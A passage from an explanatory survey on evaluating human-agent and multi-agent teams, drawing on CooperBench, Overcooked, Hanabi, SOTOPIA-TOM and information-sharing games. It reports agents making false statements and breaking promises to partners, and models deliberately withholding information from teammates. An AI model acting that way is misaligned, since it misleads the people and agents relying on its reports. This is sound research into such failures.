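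These win rates show that the person added something useful, but not how well the two coordinated. The person knows things that the lone agent doesn't, such as their own dislike of early flights, so even a poorly coordinated team can beat an agent that has to guess. If some judges helped make the plans, they may also have preferred results they had shaped. A team of two agents, one with the person's preferences in its prompt, would be a fairer comparison because it would have the same information and number of partners as the human-agent team.

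### Programmers who must merge their work

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language agents as programming partners. Each of the 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same open-source software. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on a separate copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, and each can take up to 100 actions. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes and tests both features. A small model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation, so these don't count as failures.

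The features are compatible, because the researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features and checked that it passes all the tests. But in 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions conflict when merged, so the agents usually have to agree on something. The researchers compared two copies, with one feature each, with a single agent that adds both features:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two copies, one feature each |
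|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

All the models are from 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well current models would do. But as in the maze tests, most models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even though they could write freely.

The version for the COLM 2026 conference adds a human comparison. Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same coordination constraints, while agents solved about 3 out of 10. They conclude that splitting the work doesn't cause the agents' failures, because the human pairs also had to split it.

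This result compares human pairs with agent pairs and leaves out teams of one person and one agent. The midpoint of the two success rates is 60%, but there is little reason to expect a mixed pair to score exactly that. If one careless partner is enough to break the merged code, a mixed pair could end up close to the agent pairs' 30%. If the person notices conflicts and works around them, it could approach the human pairs' 90%. Human developers may also be better programmers than the agents, which would raise their success rate even if both groups coordinated equally well.

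Another result from the same version partly addresses that problem. On tasks where each agent could add its own feature when working alone, the best models still failed about half the time as a pair. Lack of ability can't be the main reason for these failures, but chance may account for some, because an agent that adds a feature once may fail on the next attempt. If each agent succeeds 80% of the time, both succeed in only 64% of tasks, even if they never get in each other's way. Repeating the solo runs would show how many of the paired failures are due to chance.

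None of these benchmarks gives all three scores for a current language agent. *CooperBench* comes close, since a person could replace one of the two agents without any change to the tasks or tests. Developers who had already worked in human pairs on other tasks would be suitable participants, because the evaluator could compare the same people's results with human and agent partners.

### Why mixed teams lose points

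Agents can learn conventions that people don't share. In kitchens with two pots, Strouse and colleagues measured how unequally each player used them, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one pot. People averaged 0.14 and the fictitious co-play agent 0.11, while all the other agents strongly preferred one pot. Evaluators can compare such habits before people and agents play together. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learned in self-play to expect onions from the right and may not react sensibly when a person brings them from the left. Language models can also lack people's conventions. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, did better with human proxies in two-player Hanabi when its prompt explained the players' conventions.

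In the onion example, the agent may also fail just because the situation is unfamiliar. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this explained their own results, since their human-aware agent had trained with an erratic partner and so met a greater variety of situations. That variety might have helped it even if the partner hadn't resembled people. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program that can handle any situation also did badly with the human model, but they suggested testing it by training one agent on many kitchens. Jha and colleagues later trained agents this way, and the agents' success suggests that unfamiliar situations explain more of the loss in Overcooked than Carroll and colleagues thought.

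**Messages that come too late or say too little.** In *CooperBench*, agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts for most models, but didn't significantly raise any model's success rate. Khatua and colleagues found that agents often repeated status reports, left direct questions unanswered and stated things that weren't true. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of tasks ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Teams that avoided conflicts also referred more often to specific lines and files.

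Early plans may be linked to success partly because agents that would have done well anyway tend to plan early. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, they found the same pattern in seven of the eight groups, so easier tasks alone don't explain it.

All this evidence comes from agents talking to agents, and the same faults would probably affect people more. The software puts each message straight into the other agent's next prompt, while a person has to notice the message and stop working to read it. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs half a minute for a 120-word status report, which is half of a game in the study by Strouse and colleagues. To measure the effect of this reading time, an evaluator could run the same agent with and without a limit on message length.

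**Wrong beliefs about the partner.** Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed tasks and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26%, communication broke down. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes an exchange of the first kind. One agent warned its partner that adding a certain section with the first agent's code included would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that code.

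Agents can also overlook what their partner doesn't know. In one *CooperBench* case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Their edits merged successfully, but the task still failed. Real customers also don't always know the details an agent asks for, such as which order they mean.

Carroll and colleagues measured a related problem more directly by using each agent's policy to predict what people would do next in the recorded games. The self-play and population-trained agents were poor predictors, and the imitation models were much better. An agent that has played only with copies acts as if people will behave like copies too. The planning program failed in a similar way because it assumed that its partner would always take the fastest route, and real players move much more slowly.

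Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to such errors by teaching language models to distrust claims they can't check. This is sensible when a user may want to mislead the model, but an agent that works on a separate copy of the code has to rely on what its partner reports. They suggest that partners send something checkable, such as the exact first line of a new function, instead of an assurance that the work is done. Their explanation of the errors is a hypothesis, and they didn't test it by changing how a model was trained.

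**People's own errors.** People burn soup, misread instructions and press the wrong key, and testing human pairs shows how often this happens without an agent. If two people waste one soup in ten and a mixed team wastes three in ten, the agent probably contributed to the difference. But the evaluator can't simply subtract people's errors, because a partner can cause them. In Hanabi, for example, people's card plays failed far more often with one rule-based partner than with another. If an error becomes rarer when the partner changes, it is partly a coordination failure, even if a person made it.

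### When people make up for the agent

A mixed team can also score well because the person adapts to the agent. Carroll and colleagues saw this in Cramped Room. Their self-play agent always took a finished soup to the counter by the same route, even if somebody was standing in the way. People learned to keep out of its way, and the collisions stopped. The imitation model couldn't learn during a game, so it kept colliding with the agent.

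The researchers think the human-aware agent's lead was smaller with real people than in simulation because people worked out how to get good results from the self-play agents, which raised those agents' scores. The human-aware agent gained less because it needed less help. A human proxy that doesn't learn can therefore understate how well a rigid agent will do with people. But the agent's score with people doesn't show how much they had to adjust.

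One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues noticed that some partners chose a role and kept to it, which left the other role free, and found this the most efficient way to work. Their rigidity did no harm because the person could predict it. Another participant found some partners too chaotic to adapt to. Agents that are equally bad at adapting may therefore get quite different scores, depending on how easily a person can learn their habits.

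Adapting takes effort that the score doesn't measure. In the same study, the agent trained with a human model and the population-trained agent delivered similar numbers of soups with people, but people clearly preferred the agent trained with a human model (p = 0.003), possibly because they had to work harder for the same result with the other one. The study didn't measure effort.

The person can also supply a skill that the agent never learned. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent did better with Carroll and colleagues' human model than with a copy of itself. The researchers suggest that the human model's role in that kitchen was hard to learn by trial and error, so the copy played it badly. Results usually fall when a person replaces the copy, but here they rose, and an evaluator who looked only at the size of the change would conclude that the agent coordinates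 unusually well with people. *Collaborative Gym* may contain a milder case, since a person who spots a mistake in a travel plan improves the result regardless of how well the agent coordinates.

Participants' instructions affect how much they compensate for an agent. According to the project page of *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, a study of Overcooked agents, people told to score as high as possible may just adapt to the agent's strategy. The researchers therefore divided their human study into two stages. In the first, people played however they liked and then said which agents they preferred. In the second, they tried to score as many points as possible, and the researchers also examined how both players behaved. An agent that does well only in the second stage probably depends on people giving up their own way of playing.

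The accompanying paper, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), shows why human proxies can't fully replace the first stage. It compares real players with imitation models in three kitchens, using the share of soups each player delivered and the share of onions each put in the pot. The models covered only part of the human range. A proxy may never try some roles a person would, so testing with one can't show how the agent responds to them.

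Repeated games with the same partner help measure how much a person compensates for the agent. Suppose a mixed team improves from 12 points in the first game to 15 in the tenth, while pairs of people improve from 16 to 17. If the agent keeps no memory between games and its model doesn't change, the 3-point gain must come from the person or from chance. General practice probably accounts for about 1 point, as it does in the human pairs, and the other 2 come from learning the agent's habits.

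To check this, the evaluator can replace the agent in the eleventh game with another that scores about the same with newcomers but has different habits. If the team's score falls back to around 13, the person had mostly learned how to handle the first agent. If it stays near 15, they had become better at the game. When somebody uses the same assistant every day, learning how to handle it is a real gain that lasts at least until an update changes its habits.

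## Evaluating teams of more than two

Suppose a person and two agents plan a conference together. One agent finds out that the venue is too small and tells only the other agent. Each agent leaves it to the other to warn the person, who then books the venue. In a pair, whoever learns something has only one partner to tell. With a third member, the team can split into private conversations, and it may be unclear who is responsible for what. The failed booking lowers the team's score, but the evaluator can't tell from the score which agent should have spoken up. Replacing one of them with a better agent may not improve the result much, because the other agent also contributed to the failure.

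The most immediate difficulty in evaluating larger teams is the number of possible teams. A larger team can also change the task, as in Hanabi, where players on larger teams hold fewer cards each.

### Counting and sampling the teams

Take five models and count people as a sixth type. There are 21 possible pairs. For teams of four, the number of compositions is

C(6 + 4 − 1, 4) = C(9, 4) = 126

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A composition records how many members of each type the team has, but not where they sit. If the seats differ, for example because one member leads, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 seatings.

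| People in the team | Compositions | Seatings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 625 |
| 1 | 35 | 500 |
| 2 | 15 | 150 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The three middle rows contain the 55 compositions that mix people and models. Playing each once takes 80 places for people (35 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 5 × 3). With 30 teams per composition, the study has 2,400 places to fill, or 400 people playing six games each. Even then, most compositions would have only a few games in each seating, so the evaluator has to take a sample.

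The simplest method is to fill each seat at random, but about 75% of the mixed teams would then have a single person and only 3% would have three. It is better to sample in steps:

1. Decide how many teams will have one, two and three people.
2. Choose the models so that each appears equally often and meets each of the others equally often. For one person and three different models there are ten compositions. If the evaluator uses all ten, every model appears in six of them and every pair of models in three.
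3. Rotate the seats, and spread the participants so that no model meets only the strongest players.

Those ten compositions leave out the 25 in which one person works with two or three copies of the same model. An evaluator should add some of these if a customer is likely to run several copies at once.

A balanced sample can reveal that two models work badly together, but it can easily miss a problem that arises only in one combination. If exactly one of the 55 mixed compositions fails badly, a random sample of 20 has a 35/55 (about 64%) chance of missing it. The average also depends on how the compositions are weighted, and giving equal weight to teams with one, two and three people makes little sense if most users will work alone with three agents. The report should therefore list the compositions that played and the weight of each.

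### Several familiar agents among strangers

An agent may share a team with both a copy of itself and a stranger, as in some of the three-player Hanabi tests with human proxies. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) study the general case in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*. In their example, a warehouse has robots from two companies, and lifting a box takes three robots. Any one lift may involve one, two or three robots from the first company.

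In N-agent ad hoc teamwork, the developer controls N of a team's M members, and the other M − N are unfamiliar. N can change from one game to the next. If N is always 1, this is ordinary ad hoc teamwork, and if N always equals M, the developer controls the whole team. A sampling procedure that the developer can't influence picks N and then the members. The goal is to get the highest average score over the resulting teams.

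A small game shows why testing with N = 1 isn't enough. Three players each pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them picks 1. The unfamiliar players pick 1 with probability one third.

- With one controlled agent, the choice makes no difference. If it picks 1, both strangers must pick 0, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it picks 0, exactly one stranger must pick 1, which has a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
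- With two controlled agents that follow the same rule independently, the team wins at most 4/9 of the time, when each picks 1 with a probability of one third.
- If the two controlled agents instead divide the roles, so that one always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the team wins whenever the stranger picks 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

An agent that always picks 1 looks as good as any other when one copy plays with strangers, but a team with two copies never wins. An evaluator can detect this only by varying the number of copies.

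Wang, Durugkar and colleagues also trained agents for a pursuit game and four battles from the video game StarCraft. Agents trained as the only controlled member of a team and then copied into several positions did well in only some tasks. Their new method, which trains with a varying number of controlled agents and learns to predict what teammates will do, was more reliable. Its scores fell with teammates from unfamiliar training runs, but in three of the five tasks it still did significantly better than a version without the predictions. All the players were trained by trial and error. None was a person or a language model, and the controlled agents couldn't send messages.

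### Measuring one member's contribution

The most direct way to find out what a member contributes is to replace it with a stand-in, such as a simple program or a typical participant, and see how much the score falls. This can go wrong when two members can do the same job. Suppose a person P works with agents A and B, and either agent can catch errors in the budget. The table gives made-up average scores for every version of the team, with stand-ins in the other seats:

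| Original members present | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| P | 10 |
| A | 10 |
| B | 10 |
| P and A | 16 |
| P and B | 16 |
| A and B | 10 |
| P, A and B | 16 |

Replacing P lowers the score from 16 to 10. Replacing only A or only B doesn't change the score, because the other agent still catches the errors. A and B each look useless, but replacing both lowers the score to 10.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging over teams. The members join one at a time, each taking over from a stand-in, and the evaluator averages what a member adds over all possible orders:

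φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the size of the team, the sum runs over every group S of the other members, |S| is the number of members in that group, and v is the average score with that group present. A team of three can be assembled in six orders. A joins first in two of them and adds 6 points. In one order it joins after P but before B and also adds 6. In the other three, B has already joined and A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore (2 × 6 + 6 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 3. B's is also 3 and P's is 6. The three values sum to 12, the difference in average score between the original team and three stand-ins.

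A developer who wants to know whether this team can do without A needs the replacement result, which is zero as long as B stays. The Shapley value is more useful for judging what A adds across many possible teams.

Single replacement and the Shapley value both depend on the stand-in, since a member looks more valuable if its replacement is poor. The Shapley value also requires testing 2ⁿ versions of a team of n members, which is 8 for three members and 16 for four, but it doesn't necessarily require many more games. For three members, if scores are equally noisy in all eight versions and the evaluator splits the same total number of games evenly among them, the standard error is only about 5% larger than for a single replacement. Organising the versions is harder, especially when people have to fill some of the positions.

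A skilled member who ignores everybody can still add many points, so a high contribution does not prove good teamwork. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues point to earlier work on robot football that tries to separate cooperation from general skill. In a test with people, counting handovers and ignored offers serves a similar purpose.

### Groups whose guesses must add up

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares groups of people with groups of language models. No group contained both, so the results don't directly show how a model works with people. But the task, Group Binary Search, isolates the problem of deciding who should react, which any team of more than two faces.

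Each player submits a number, and the sum must match a hidden target. After each round, all players receive the same feedback. Directional feedback gives only "too high" or "too low", while numerical feedback also gives the size of the error. The players can't talk or see each other's numbers, and a game lasts at most 15 rounds.

Suppose the sum of three players' numbers is 12 too high. They hit the target if each subtracts 4, or if one subtracts 12 and the others do nothing. If all three subtract 12, the sum drops by 36 and ends up 24 too low.

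The human data came from an experiment published in 2011, with 18 sessions of 2 to 17 players. Each session had ten games that alternated between the two kinds of feedback. Maini and colleagues gave the models the same group sizes and targets. The table shows the average number of rounds to a solution, with numerical feedback first and directional feedback second. The single-model groups in the table reasoned in writing before they answered:

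| Group | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 / 9.3 | 8.7 / 10.8 | 11.1 / 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 / 6.7 | 8.1 / 7.6 | 12.9 / 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 / 6.7 | 8.4 / 10.5 | 12.0 / 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 / 8.1 | 13.7 / 11.6 | 15.0 / 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 / 7.2 | 14.6 / 10.0 | 14.8 / 14.1 |
| Several models mixed | 13.8 / 8.4 | 15.0 / 11.0 | 15.0 / 14.1 |

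With directional feedback, all the model groups of two or three players needed fewer rounds than people did. People in small groups needed about five fewer rounds when they knew the size of the error, but this information slowed down Gemini, Llama and the mixed groups. A group with an average of 15.0 reached the round limit in every game.

The main reason seems to be that the models overreacted. For every 10 points of error, human groups corrected their sum by about 7.7 points on average and model groups by about 13.9, so the models tended to jump from one side of the target to the other. People also often left their number alone. No model ever kept the same number for an entire game, but in numerical games 4% of the people in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large groups did, which left fewer players to coordinate.

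Human groups improved by about 0.6 rounds per game with numerical feedback and 0.9 with directional feedback. Most model groups didn't improve, although their prompts contained the results of all earlier games. Maini and colleagues also told models in small groups to develop consistent roles and adapt to the group, but this usually raised the number of rounds.

The models are now old, and several of the larger group sizes had only one session, so the exact scores matter less than the measures. In almost any repeated task, an evaluator can measure how often each member changes course and how strongly the team reacts to an error. Maini and colleagues suggest that overreacting models and cautious people might balance each other in a mixed group. They didn't test this, and a person might just as easily find it impossible to predict teammates who change their numbers every round.

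### Agents that don't pass on what others need

Players in Group Binary Search can't help by sharing information, whereas *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game that consists entirely of sharing it, without penalty. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds and hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. A public list shows who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like, and the sender keeps a copy.

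The instructions tell everyone to maximise the group's total revenue. But an agent earns revenue only from the tasks it completes, so it gains nothing for itself by answering a request.

If every agent asks for what it needs, answers every request and submits finished tasks immediately, each task takes two rounds. The group should then complete about 10 × 2 × (20 / 2) = 200 tasks. A program that follows this plan averaged slightly more, 204, because agents need to ask for less as information spreads.

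A group can fall short because its members don't ask and submit properly, or because they don't answer. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one side at a time. In one condition, software sends all the requests and the models only decide whether to answer. In the other, software answers every request truthfully and the models only have to ask and submit. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the 204:

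| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The clearest contrast is between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups of o3 did almost perfectly when software answered for them, so they could ask and submit. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when software asked for them, so they were willing to answer. The two models need different remedies. Yadav and colleagues found that explicit instructions on when to ask, send and submit helped models that struggled with the task, while a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information.

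The separation isn't perfect. Automating the requests should only make the task easier, yet o3-mini fell from 50% to 17%, even though it had answered 95% of requests without automation. The automation must have changed how it behaved, perhaps because each agent faced many more requests. A low score in that condition can therefore reflect trouble with the volume of requests as well as unwillingness to help. In their written reasoning, the models often described withholding as a deliberate strategy, but such reasoning isn't always the true cause of a decision.

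General ability correlated only weakly with the group's result (0.16), though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. More importantly, every teammate was a copy of the same model. A person who gets no answer might ask again or complain, and this experiment doesn't show whether o3 would then send the information. An evaluator could find out by replacing one of the ten agents with a person. Automated requests would also be useful in a study with people, because every agent would receive the same requests at the same times.

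### Knowing whom to tell

In a workplace, some information is only for certain colleagues. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can handle this in 160 scenarios with three to five roles. In one, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the personnel officer must not reveal that a certain employee is on protected leave.

YS and colleagues had to change the software to make this possible. The original version was for two agents and showed every message to both, so a third agent would have read messages meant for somebody else. In the new version, agents can write to everyone or only to chosen recipients. Another model, GPT-5.2, reads the conversation and judges four things, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

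- Disclosure (D): did the agents share what they should, and withhold what they should, using the right channel?
- Inquiry (I): did they ask the right colleague for what they needed?
- Efficiency (E): how early did they receive it?
- Privacy violations (V): how often did they reveal something to people who must not know it?

The combined score is (D × I × E × (1 − V))^(1/4), so a very low value for one factor sharply lowers the whole score.

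The teams again consisted of copies of one model. The best result came from GPT-5 with a "coach", an extra call to the same model before each message that analyses what the others know and want. YS and colleagues also had groups of three people act out five of the scenarios:

| | People, 5 scenarios | GPT-5 with coach, 160 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Inquiry | 0.78 | 0.29 |
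| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Privacy violations | 0 | 0.06 |
| Combined score | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The figures for GPT-5 come from the main results, in which the models exchanged information sooner than people did, although people asked better questions and revealed no secrets. In their comparison of models with people, YS and colleagues list an efficiency of only 0.45 for the best model, which would make people look faster.

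Five conversations are far too few for a precise comparison, and the models' average covers many scenarios that no person played. But the gap in inquiry is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap arose mainly because questions went unasked, which accounted for about 80% of the models' failed inquiries. Only about 10% went to the wrong colleague. The privacy figures are less certain because human checkers agreed with only 82% of the judge's decisions about violations.

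This human baseline shows that people can do the task with each other, but not how they would do it with an agent that rarely asks questions. A person might volunteer the missing facts or assume that an agent that doesn't ask already knows them.

### What a team loses when it splits the information

Poor results in a team whose members know different things can come from bad communication or from a hard decision. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, separate the two with a three-member task, in which a leader and two workers divide up jobs. Each knows only their own resources and some of the shared ones. They can talk for up to six rounds, and the leader makes the final decision. The researchers compared this team with a single agent that has all the information, and with a team whose members all have all the information. The scores are percentages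 of the best possible result, without mathematical tools:

| Model | Team, divided information | One agent, all information | Team, all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 59 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 41 | 55 |

Teams with divided information score lower than teams whose members all know everything, by 34 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 5 for GPT-4.1-mini, which does badly even with full information. Comparing the divided-information team with a single agent would not have shown this effect. For GLM-4.7, that team and the single agent score almost the same, because the team loses about as much from dividing the information as it gains from discussion. Part of that gain may come from having more time to think, since the single agent had to decide in one round.

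Each team consisted of copies of the same model, and there was no human comparison. But the same three conditions would work with people, and would show whether a mixed team fails to share information or fails to use it.

Teams can struggle to use a member's expertise even when everyone knows who the expert is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models did classic group exercises such as ranking the items to save from a shipwreck. The teams did substantially worse than their best member, even when the prompt named that member as the expert. Human teams in earlier studies matched their expert once they knew who it was. The language-model teams had no human members, but if models also give a human expert too little weight, adding one to a team of agents may help less than expected.

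### Putting several people and several agents in one team

None of these experiments with language models put people and models in the same team, and YS and colleagues name mixed groups as a task for future work. Comparing all-human teams with all-model teams can't show how a mixed team would do. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of models had ideas rated 0.30 for creativity on average, compared with 0.15 for 114 human teams of three or six. But single models also scored between 0.25 and 0.31, so we can learn little about teamwork from this result.

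Simulating the human members is risky too. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) reports on 187 four-person groups that did the shipwreck exercise. When models wrote such group discussions, the conversations developed in ways that never occurred in the human data.

A study of mixed teams can extend the midpoint comparison used for pairs. Suppose four people average 16 points and four copies of an agent average 18. If each member contributed the same amount regardless of teammates, a team with one person would score 17.5 and a team with three people would score 16.5. If the actual scores are 12 and 16, the loss relative to these predictions is 5.5 points when the person is outnumbered and 0.5 when the agent is, possibly because the copies share habits that the lone person doesn't know. To check this, the evaluator can replace the copies with three different models of similar skill and see whether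 the loss shrinks.

The records should show who received each message and when, because a person can be left out of a team that communicates constantly. Agents can also overwhelm that person, because three agents sending status reports produce three times as much to read as one. In CooperBench, the two programmers' agents could overwhelm only each other with messages.

Larger teams also make recruitment harder. In the shipwreck study, the researchers had to drop the whole group whenever one member left early, and 76 of the 824 people who enrolled are missing from the final sample. If each participant has a 5% chance of leaving, about 19% of four-person groups will be incomplete (1 − 0.95⁴). Team members also share one result, so 100 participants in two-person teams provide only 50 independent scores.
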